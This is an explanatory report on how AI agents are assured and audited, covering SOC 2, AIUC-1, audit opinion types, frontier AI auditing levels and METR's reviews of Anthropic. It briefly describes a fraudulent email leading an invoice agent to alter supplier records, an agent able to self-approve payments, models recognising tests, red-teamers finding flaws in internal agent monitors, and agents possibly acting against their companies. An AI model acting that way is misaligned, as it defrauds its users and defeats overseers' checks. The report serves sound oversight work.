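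An assessment can also depend on controls that customers are supposed to run. Mango Practice's management stated that its controls had worked well enough to meet its commitments if its customers' and suppliers' controls had worked too. The vendor of an invoice agent might assume that each customer sets a payment limit and confirms changes of bank details by phone. If a customer does neither, the vendor's report is still accurate, but it gives that customer's suppliers little protection.

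The third gap concerns the vendor's own suppliers. A vendor can use the *inclusive* method, in which the auditor also tests the supplier's controls, or the *carve-out* method, which leaves those controls out. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that a vendor using a carve-out must list the kinds of controls it assumes the supplier has. The British cloud company ANS (2025) carved out Microsoft Azure, which hosts its services. Its report states that the description "does not disclose the actual controls at the subservice organization".

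This matters more for an agent's model than for ordinary hosting, because a hosting company stores and runs the software, while the model helps decide whom to pay. If the vendor carves out the model developer, a buyer can try to rely on the developer's own report instead. Salesforce, for example, offers customers OpenAI's SOC 2 report as a separate document, under confidentiality terms described in Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report*. But the buyer could then have two clean reports about data security without either auditor having checked whether the model recognizes a fraudulent change of bank details. The developer could also replace the model while both reports were still current.

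AIUC-1 partly closes this gap, because its testers test the whole agent, including the model. It requires vendors to investigate their model suppliers' data handling, security and compliance, but it doesn't specify how often the model may make mistakes. For cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, it still relies mainly on the developer's own test results. AIUC acknowledges that a supplier's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a customer has set up a particular use properly.

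### How working controls fail together

Suppose the invoice firm has three checks against payment fraud. The payment system pays only accounts listed in the supplier file, a second AI model reviews each payment, and a clerk compares the day's payments with the supplier file. In tests, each check catches 90% of frauds. If their misses were unrelated, one fraud in a thousand would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of the frauds each check misses are also missed by the other two, at least 5% of all frauds get past all three, 50 times as many.

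One fraudulent email could easily get a false payment past all three checks. If the email leads the agent to change the supplier file, the payment system and the clerk will both compare the payment with the false account number. The second model may read the same email and be misled by it. All three checks would have worked as designed, and an auditor who tested them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

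Yorke's experiment shows how strongly errors can overlap. Each of the eight setups disagreed with human coders on about 30% of the questions. If those errors had been independent, all eight setups would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,199 questions with complete results. Instead, all eight disagreed with the human label and agreed with each other on 191 questions. Some human labels may be debatable, and some overlap is expected because every setup used the same model. But a firm that uses one model to both make and review payments would have the same weakness.

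A SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion on the controls as a whole, so a careful auditor might notice that two of the checks depend on the supplier file. A more direct test is to send a fake notice of new bank details through the entire system and see whether the agent pays the new account.

AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". If every certified agent is tested against the same set of attacks and passes, they may all still be vulnerable to an attack that the testers didn't include.

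### What the invoice agent's vendor could advertise

This table applies if the vendor has completed each assessment and the invoice agent is within its scope. The SOC 2 rows apply if the vendor also included processing integrity.

| Framework | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | "An independent accountant found the design of our payment controls suitable on August 1." | "Our payment controls worked all year." |
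| SOC 2 Type 2 | "An independent accountant found that our payment controls worked from January to December, assuming that our customers and suppliers ran theirs." | "Our agent is safe" or "Our controls prevented fraud." |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "We hold a certificate for our AI management system, which covers our invoice agent." | "Our invoice agent is ISO certified." |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "We use NIST's framework to assess and manage our agent's risks." | "Our agent meets NIST's safety standard." |
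| AIUC-1 | "Our invoice agent holds an AIUC-1 certificate, and testers last tried to make it take unauthorized actions in September." | "A person approves our agent's payments" or "Our agent is certified safe." |

### Does certification improve practice?

Defenders of certification argue that preparing for an assessment makes companies fix problems. A vendor that applies for AIUC-1 might discover that it never set a transaction limit and would then have to set one. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to audit against the standard, calls AIUC-1 the only certification that combines an auditor's review of the agent's code, settings and logs with thousands of hostile prompts.

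They also argue that a shared standard gives buyers a common set of minimum requirements. Limebear, writing for the voice AI company ElevenLabs in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, says that standards for card payments and cloud services spared businesses "extensive one-off vetting". A shared standard could help small buyers most, because they can't afford to test an agent themselves.

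None of these defenders shows that certified agents cause less harm than others. They describe what the assessment requires, and most of them earn money from certification or use it to sell products. AIUC discloses its commercial interest. Even if certified agents did have fewer incidents, the reason might be that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. Better evidence would come from counting an agent's wrong actions per 10,000 tasks before and after its vendor prepared for certification, with the same monitoring both times.

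Critics give reasons to doubt the benefits, but they have no measured outcomes either. Zeltser points out that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that current approaches to AI auditing standards are insufficient and "can be actively harmful". Yorke also reviewed 37 British and EU policy documents. Both sets call for testing and oversight, but they don't consistently call for organizations to report errors that several systems share.

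The case for certification as a common minimum standard is stronger than the case that it makes agents safer. A buyer who knows that outsiders tested an agent's payment tools in the past three months is better informed than one who has only the vendor's word. But certificates set a common standard only if they cover similar things, and vendors choose much of the scope. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

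## Qualified, adverse and withheld audit opinions

An audit has more possible outcomes than a certificate, which a company either holds or doesn't. The auditor may conclude that a statement is right, that it is right except for a particular problem, or that it is wrong, and may decline to give an opinion if they can't get enough evidence. Auditors developed these options for company accounts, but accountants also use them for other statements, such as those in SOC 2 reports, and could use them for claims about AI agents.

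The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for these opinions in audits of US public companies in *AS 3105* (2017). The international equivalent is *ISA 705 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Both cover financial statements. For other subjects, accountants can use the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which has much the same scheme, or, in the US, the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's standards cover controls over a system's security, among other subjects, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

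### From criteria to an opinion

An accountant starts with *criteria*, the benchmarks used to judge a statement. Under the IAASB's assurance standard, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's readers must have access to them. The invoice firm's payment policy could serve as criteria if the firm shared it with those readers. If no suitable criteria exist, the accountant normally has to turn down the job.

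The accountant then gathers *evidence*, which must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. A large amount of poor evidence may not be enough. Evidence from outside the firm is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and what accountants observe themselves is more reliable than what staff tell them. Trying to make a test payment without approval therefore provides better evidence than asking the IT manager whether the approval step works.

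An error is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's readers. Materiality depends partly on the error's size, but the IAASB also lists whether someone caused it on purpose and whether it broke the law. Small errors can add up to a material one, so the accountant keeps track of all but the clearly trivial ones. In the standard's example, an organization complied with nine provisions of a law but not with a tenth. Whether it complied with the law as a whole depends partly on how significant the tenth provision is.

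An accountant could therefore conclude that a claim about "every" payment is correct "in all material respects" despite one unapproved payment, although that payment would contradict the claim under Zhao's method.

### The two-by-two rule

An auditor who can't give a clean opinion must decide whether the problem is a known error or missing evidence, and whether its effects are *pervasive*. Under IAASB rules, effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular parts of the accounts, affect a substantial proportion of them, or concern a disclosure fundamental to readers' understanding.

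| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In the IAASB's model reports, a company that overvalues its inventory gets a qualified opinion, because the rest of its accounts can still be fair. A company that leaves a subsidiary out of its group accounts gets an adverse opinion, because including it would change many of the figures. In the PCAOB's example, a company gets a disclaimer because it didn't count its inventory for two years and no longer had records of what some of its property cost.

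The standards also control the wording. A qualified opinion must include a phrase such as "except for". The PCAOB prohibits "subject to" because it isn't clear or forceful enough. When evidence is missing, the exception must refer to the possible errors in the accounts, not just to the limits on the auditor's work. An auditor who disclaims an opinion under the IAASB's standard can write that the company engaged them to audit the accounts, but not that they did so.

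Other rules stop auditors from softening bad news. An auditor who knows that the accounts are materially wrong can't issue a disclaimer to avoid saying so. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole generally can't add a clean opinion on selected items. The PCAOB says the added opinion would "overshadow or contradict" the main finding.

When a company restricts access to evidence, the IAASB requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction and, if management refuses, to tell the company's board and look for other evidence. If no other evidence exists and the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where possible, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The PCAOB usually expects a disclaimer when a client significantly restricts the audit.

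### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants can also do more or less work before they reach a conclusion. For *reasonable assurance*, they reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For *limited assurance*, they do less work and accept a higher risk, although the result must still be meaningful to readers. In the AICPA's standards, an *examination* gives reasonable assurance and a *review* gives limited assurance. According to the Journal of Accountancy, proposed revisions to those standards state that an accountant does significantly less to evaluate evidence in a review than in an examination.

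The report's wording shows which kind of work the accountant did. A reasonable assurance report words its conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the firm complied, in all material respects, with its payment policy." A limited assurance report under the IAASB's standard words it negatively: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the firm did not comply. Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020) explains that in the US, an accountant doing a review reports whether they are "aware of any material modifications that should be made".

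A clean result means little unless readers know how much the accountant tested. Suppose the invoice agent sent 36,200 payments over $5,000 in six months. One accountant interviews staff and checks 20 of these payments at random, while another checks 300, and both find that an employee approved every payment in their sample. By the formula for clean tests, up to 13.9% of the payments, or about 5,000, could still lack approval given the smaller sample, compared with about 1%, or 360, given the larger one. These sample sizes are invented, and the standards leave the amount of testing to the accountant's judgment.

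The threshold for materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what readers need to know. The IAASB requires a limited assurance report to state that its level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. A firm that advertises such a report as "independently verified" omits that warning.

US accountants can also examine something that a company has never measured. This newer service, called a direct examination, still gives reasonable assurance, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A vendor that had never counted its agent's wrong payments could hire an accountant to count them before advertising an error rate.

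### Four invented reports on the invoice agent

In this invented example, the firm asks an accountant for reasonable assurance on one statement: "From January to June 2026, our agent could not send a payment over $5,000 until an employee approved it." The agent sent 36,200 payments over $5,000 in that period, about 200 a day.

The accountant compares the bank's list of transfers with the approval log, checks who had access to the system, and tries to send test payments without approval. During a short outage in April, three payments went out without approval, and a clerk approved them an hour later. The accountant judges these immaterial and issues a clean report. If an employee had used the outage to pay a friend, even one payment might have been material.

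Now suppose the approval logs for 11 days in March are missing. The accountant first looks for other evidence, such as the bank's record of who authorized each transfer. If that evidence is sufficient, the report can still be clean. Without it, the accountant can't tell whether the control worked for about 2,200 payments, 6% of the total. The gap is big enough to matter to a supplier but affects only a small, identifiable part of the period, so the accountant issues a qualified report. The result might be different if the firm had made half its large payments in those 11 days, or if someone had deleted the logs on purpose.

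A bypass is more serious. Suppose the agent had an administrator's password, left over from installation, that let it approve its own payments throughout the six months. The firm's statement describes what the agent could do, so it is wrong for every large payment even if the agent never used the password, and the accountant issues an adverse report. If the firm had claimed only that employees approved the payments, the accountant would have to find out who used the password. If the log couldn't distinguish the agent from an employee, the accountant should probably issue a disclaimer.

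If a model supplier refused to share its records, none of these reports would change, because the accountant can check approvals without them. But the accountant couldn't check the statement "From January to June 2026, our agent ran only on the model version we tested in December" if only the supplier knew which version handled each request. The missing evidence would concern every payment the agent made, so the accountant would disclaim a conclusion.

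| Report | A sentence the firm could fairly publish | A sentence that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "An independent accountant concluded that, in all material respects, our agent could not send payments over $5,000 without an employee's approval from January to June 2026." | "An independent accountant confirmed that our agent cannot send large payments without approval." |
| Qualified | "An independent accountant concluded that our agent could not send payments over $5,000 without an employee's approval from January to June 2026, except for the possible effects of 11 days in March for which our logs are missing." | "An independent accountant found no unapproved payments over $5,000 from January to June 2026." |
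| Adverse | "An independent accountant concluded that our approval step did not work as we described from January to June 2026, because our agent could bypass it." | "An independent accountant has completed a six-month examination of our approval step." |
| Disclaimer | "An independent accountant could not reach a conclusion on whether our agent ran only on the model version we tested, because our supplier refused access to its records." | "An independent accountant found no sign that our agent ran on an untested model." |

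The misleading sentence for the clean report presents a conclusion about an earlier six-month period as a promise about today. The other three misleading sentences could be literally true, but they leave out what the accountant concluded or couldn't check.

A clean report can also mislead readers who don't see the statement it covers. If the firm accurately states that the agent could bypass the approval step, the IAASB allows the accountant to give an unqualified conclusion, provided the terms of the engagement specifically require a report on the firm's statement. The accountant must draw attention to the admission, but the firm could still truthfully advertise a clean report on a control that didn't work.

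### What AI safety reports could borrow

AI safety reports could use a standard form for conclusions that hold with specific exceptions. Suppose a vendor tests its agent on invoices in English and Spanish, then sells it in Japan as well. A qualified conclusion would give the vendor's error rate and state that it does not cover Japanese invoices. A buyer is more likely to see that exception in the conclusion than in a technical appendix.

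They could also use a standard form for saying "we could not tell". Apollo Research came close to doing so when it treated its own tests of GPT-6 Astra as inconclusive. In an auditor's terms, the possibility that a model recognizes when it is being tested is a pervasive problem, because it could affect every test of the model's behavior. Leaving a language untested is usually a limited problem. If a safety report lists both under "limitations", readers have to work out for themselves which one undermines the whole conclusion.

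The PCAOB tells auditors who disclaim an opinion not to list the procedures they performed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. This rule would work badly for AI safety claims, because AI researchers need to know which tests someone ran, even if the results are inconclusive. A company could publish the test results in a separate technical document and keep the disclaimer at the top of its public summary.

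The scheme would also have little effect if companies could hide bad results. US public companies have to file audited accounts, but a firm that commissions a voluntary report on its agent can choose not to publish an adverse one. Published disclaimers might be even rarer, because under the IAASB's standard accountants should accept a job only if they expect to get the evidence they need. If the model supplier had announced its refusal in advance, the accountant would probably have declined the job, and the public would have seen no report. Buyers could partly solve this by requiring vendors to commission a report on a fixed statement and share it whatever the result.

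### How well the comparison with finance holds

Financial auditors have detailed criteria. In the inventory example, accounting rules require the company to value its goods at the lower of what they cost and what it could get for them, so the auditor can calculate the error. There is no comparable rule for how often an agent may pay the wrong supplier. Even laws can leave the criteria open. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the EU's AI Act expects the people overseeing a high-risk system to "correctly interpret" its output, but doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation must be or how anyone should check it.

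This is a much bigger problem for the claim "our agent is safe" than for the statement about approvals. The IAASB lets accountants use criteria that don't come from a law or an expert body if they are suitable and available to readers, so the invoice firm can use its own payment policy as the criteria. As with SOC 2, a firm could set itself an easy standard, but the criteria must be neutral and complete, so the accountant has grounds to object to a policy that, for example, ignores split payments.

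Another difference is that an audit of accounts covers a past period, while a buyer mainly wants to know what an agent will do next month. A company's accounts for 2025 remain correct if its business changes in 2026. The IAASB says that accountants who report on a process do not conclude whether it will keep working, and they have no duty to do further checks after signing the report. The difference is one of degree, because investors also use old accounts to guess at the future, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. A report on an agent should therefore name the versions it covers, and the firm should stop citing the report as current after a significant change.

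Few accountants could judge an AI model without help. They may rely on an outside expert, but the IAASB requires them to assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and they remain solely responsible for the conclusion. An expert who played a major part in preparing the firm's statement may not be objective. The IAASB (2026) amendments on using outside experts apply to assurance work that begins on or after December 15, 2026.

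The comparison with auditing holds best for claims about payments, approvals and other actions that leave records outside the agent. If a firm asked for a report on the claim that its agent has no hidden objectives, an accountant who followed the standards would have to decline the job or state that they could not reach a conclusion.

### The expectation gap

Readers often believe that an audit covers more than it does. Accounting scholars call this the expectation gap, which Seth and Sankarapu describe as the difference between what auditors can verify and what users of financial statements expect. The "audit gap" in their paper is instead the difference between the evidence that AI laws presume and the access that outside assessors can get. Both gaps can affect the same claim. For example, customers may assume that an "independently assessed" model was searched for hidden objectives when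 the assessors had no way to do so.

An expectation gap can arise because the auditor did poor work, because the standards require too little, or because readers expect something no audit could provide. Each cause needs a different remedy. If suppliers think the invoice firm's clean report means the agent never pays the wrong account, a more careful accountant wouldn't help, because the report covers only approvals. The firm could explain this limit more clearly or commission a second report on wrong payments.

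The IAASB lets accountants assume that readers know the subject reasonably well, will study the information with reasonable diligence, and understand that the report allows for immaterial errors. A consumer who sees the word "audited" in an advertisement for a shopping agent probably doesn't meet any of these assumptions. A report that is clear to a purchasing department can therefore mislead the public when a company quotes it in an advertisement.

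The technical terms are easy to misunderstand. In ordinary English, a "qualified opinion" could mean the opinion of a qualified person, and an "unqualified opinion" sounds worse, although it is the better result. A company that received a qualified opinion could truthfully advertise a "qualified opinion from an independent auditor", and many customers would take it as praise. Plain wording such as "correct except for 11 days in March" avoids this confusion.

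Regulators have tried to close the gap by changing what auditors write. The PCAOB tells auditors not to write that accounts are fair "when read in conjunction with Note 1", because readers are likely to misunderstand that phrase. The National Law Review reported that US regulators approved sweeping changes to audit reports in 2017, meant to make them more informative to investors. For other assurance work, the IAASB doesn't let accountants report with a symbol alone. A written report must be readily available wherever the symbol appears, for example through a link. A badge on an AI agent's sales page should meet at least that standard.

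A company can also test whether a claim misleads readers before advertising it. The invoice firm could show 200 suppliers its proposed sentence about the clean report and ask them whether the accountant checked that payments went to the right accounts. If 120 of them answered yes, the firm would know that the sentence misleads most of its readers, even though every word is accurate.

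## How far independent assessors can confirm developers' claims

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do much of the outside checking of AI developers, but they have no settled rules on how much they must examine before they publish a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which has 48 authors from universities, evaluators, policy groups and companies, proposes some. Outside experts would verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security by examining information the public can't see, such as internal test logs, and would publish their conclusions. A frontier developer is a company whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best.

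### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit shouldn't carry the same weight as a three-year one, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time | Access | If the developer tries to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of one system; sees a few internal documents | The assessor would probably miss it, having taken most company statements on trust |
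| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Sees part of the system's inner workings, internal safety documents and samples of logs; interviews staff across departments | The assessor could catch cherry-picked results but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Can examine any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The assessor would catch most of it, unless someone corrupted the monitoring |
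| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The assessor should catch even a well-funded, determined effort |

"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI, and says the most advanced companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but acknowledges that some other fields wouldn't call it an audit. It forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

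Suppose a frontier developer itself sells the invoice agent and claims that fraudsters rarely fool it. An AAL-1 team could spend three weeks sending the agent fake invoices and report how many it paid. The team would have to take the developer's word that customers get the same version.

At AAL-2, the team could rerun a sample of the developer's own fraud tests to see whether the published error rate was a fair summary. It could also compare the statistical signature of the tested model with that of the deployed one, and read the release records to see whether staff followed the company's approval process. If the developer had built a version with weaker safeguards for one large customer, the team could still miss it. An AAL-3 team would have the right to look at every version, and its conclusion would lapse when the developer made a material change. AAL-4 is for readers who think the developer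 might fake the logs.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap of this sort in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on some contractors' traffic for eleven months. An assessor who tested only the public product could have accurately reported that the filters worked there. An AAL-2 team might have found the gap, but only if its sample included the contractors.

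Even AAL-4 leaves out two things that matter for agents. Brundage and colleagues cover only companies that develop frontier AI, not those that just use it, so no level would confirm that the furniture maker's employees approve its large payments. The levels also measure how well an audit would hold up if the company tried to deceive the auditors, not whether the model hides its objectives. The paper lists unknown weaknesses in the best alignment methods among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. A developer with a high-level audit could show convincingly that it had concealed nothing it knew about, and still not know whether its model has hidden objectives.

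### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best public record of such work is METR's reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR read an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly.

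The next review, in May, was harsher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also said that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

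That possibility became the main disagreement over the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's text. The public version described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

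The public sentence was literally consistent with the estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about which side of 2 was correct. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As summarized by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause.

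METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

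### What Anthropic redacted

On the same day, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving by October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa notes that the team wasn't unanimous.

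The public evidence for this is a composite benchmark score that had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader with only these numbers couldn't tell whether Anthropic was above or below a factor of two.

METR had more evidence to work with, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish,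 the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that development was proceeding "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, according to "an independent monitoring group". It left out the finding's uncertainty range and its limit to well-specified tasks.

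### The access terms of October 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its other evaluators.

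Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six-member METR team publishes. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An earlier review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), had weaker terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. It covered another part of the August report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The November review had better terms but was published with most of its key evidence removed, probably because its team saw far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

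The terms of the November reviews allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. This right is almost as important as the right to publish, because readers who don't know that something is missing will assume they have seen all the evidence.

METR's November study looks roughly like AAL-2 work on a single question. It lasted months and drew on internal records and interviews. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models. The October review did not test a system, so in that respect it fell short of AAL-1.

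### How the reviews differ from an audit opinion

METR's November verdict on the August report resembles an auditor's qualified opinion, since METR accepted the main conclusion about risk and objected to one part. But METR's phrase "we think it is plausible" lacks the fixed meaning that "qualified" has for auditors, so careful readers could disagree about how serious the objection was.

The criteria were also less independent and less precise than accounting rules. Anthropic wrote the threshold that METR judged the report against, although it did so before METR made its judgement. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. A company that publishes accounts can also change some of its accounting policies, but only within rules set by an outside body. The threshold is also hard to measure,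 because there is no agreed unit for "overall capabilities progress". Competent people with the same data can get 1.1 or 2.9, so an accountant might well refuse to use it as a criterion.

Anthropic decided what its report covered, and METR reviewed it one section at a time. METR's *Updates* page lists two reviews of the August report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. Neither covers the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the missing filters. A financial auditor, by contrast, would check both a company's sales and its debts before approving its accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management and meant to represent the public interest, may request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

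When METR criticized the February report, Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published its original review, an updated one, and an appendix explaining the differences. Financial auditors also let companies correct their accounts before signing off, but the public normally doesn't see the auditor's initial assessment. METR's practice is better in this respect because it lets readers see what the company changed in response to criticism.

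But if Anthropic had refused to change anything, METR could only have published its criticism, whereas regulators can act on an unfavorable audit opinion on a listed company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to handle disputes over access, and assessors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds evidence without good reason. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could take away a bad assessor's accreditation.

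Such a body would help with redaction too. Confidentiality alone doesn't make METR's work worse than that of financial auditors, who don't publish their clients' ledgers either. But the PCAOB can inspect auditors' files, and METR has no equivalent inspector. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and in some cases to regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions in the November study and suggests that Congress seek the full version.

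### Who pays and who grants access

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. This is an advantage over ordinary auditors, whose clients pay them. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, but only at AAL-3 and above.

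For an evaluator, access is harder to replace than money. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may worry about being invited back, and the developer can turn to a more lenient one. Nothing in METR's November reviews suggests that it softened them for this reason, but outsiders would not see which questions an evaluator had decided not to ask.

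Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

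Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. The right to publish addresses part of the criticism, but the point about revocation still seems correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas METR's team is there because Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic defines independent evaluators as those who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment meets the financial condition more clearly than the operational one.

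The power to redact creates a sharper conflict of interest, because the company decides whether a fact is sensitive even when publishing it might embarrass the company. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting is plausible, since publishing details that would help rivals build powerful models faster could be dangerous. Readers can't distinguish those details from ones that merely look bad, but METR can. It could also tell readers which conclusions relied on redacted evidence, though it didn't endorse Anthropic's reasoning. Having a neutral person rule on each disputed redaction would be a stronger safeguard.

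Assessors' funders can have interests too. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Its funders include former employees of AI companies, as well as AIUC, the startup that sells AIUC-1 certificates and insurance for agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two authors who work at AIUC and three who work at METR.

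Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers the data they need to price AI risks, and recommend that governments require frontier companies to have explicit insurance coverage when bidding for public contracts. AIUC would gain if governments followed this advice. As with the certificates, AIUC probably has an interest in strict testing only for the harms it insures, and no insurer could cover the largest catastrophes.

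Former employees are a more mixed group of donors. They may know which records to ask for, and some give money because they think their old employer needs watching. Some may also still own shares in it and would profit if a favorable audit raised the share price. Anthropic's rule against equity, as worded, applies to evaluators but doesn't mention their donors. Readers can still judge the case for auditing on its arguments, but assessors should publish who funds them and what those funders own. The paper itself calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships.

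### Whether assessment by invitation is worth having

The best argument for these reviews is that they have produced findings the host company would probably have preferred to avoid. Without METR, readers of the August report wouldn't have known that the private version's conclusions were more tentative than the public version's. METR's study also included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump, and that including the internal models rules this out.

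Invited assessors have also found practical faults. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the US found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

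Several companies may also accept the same terms, which makes their practices easier to compare. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that agents working inside these companies might act against them. According to METR (2026), the companies approved which private evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it, which leaves readers in a much stronger position than they were in November.

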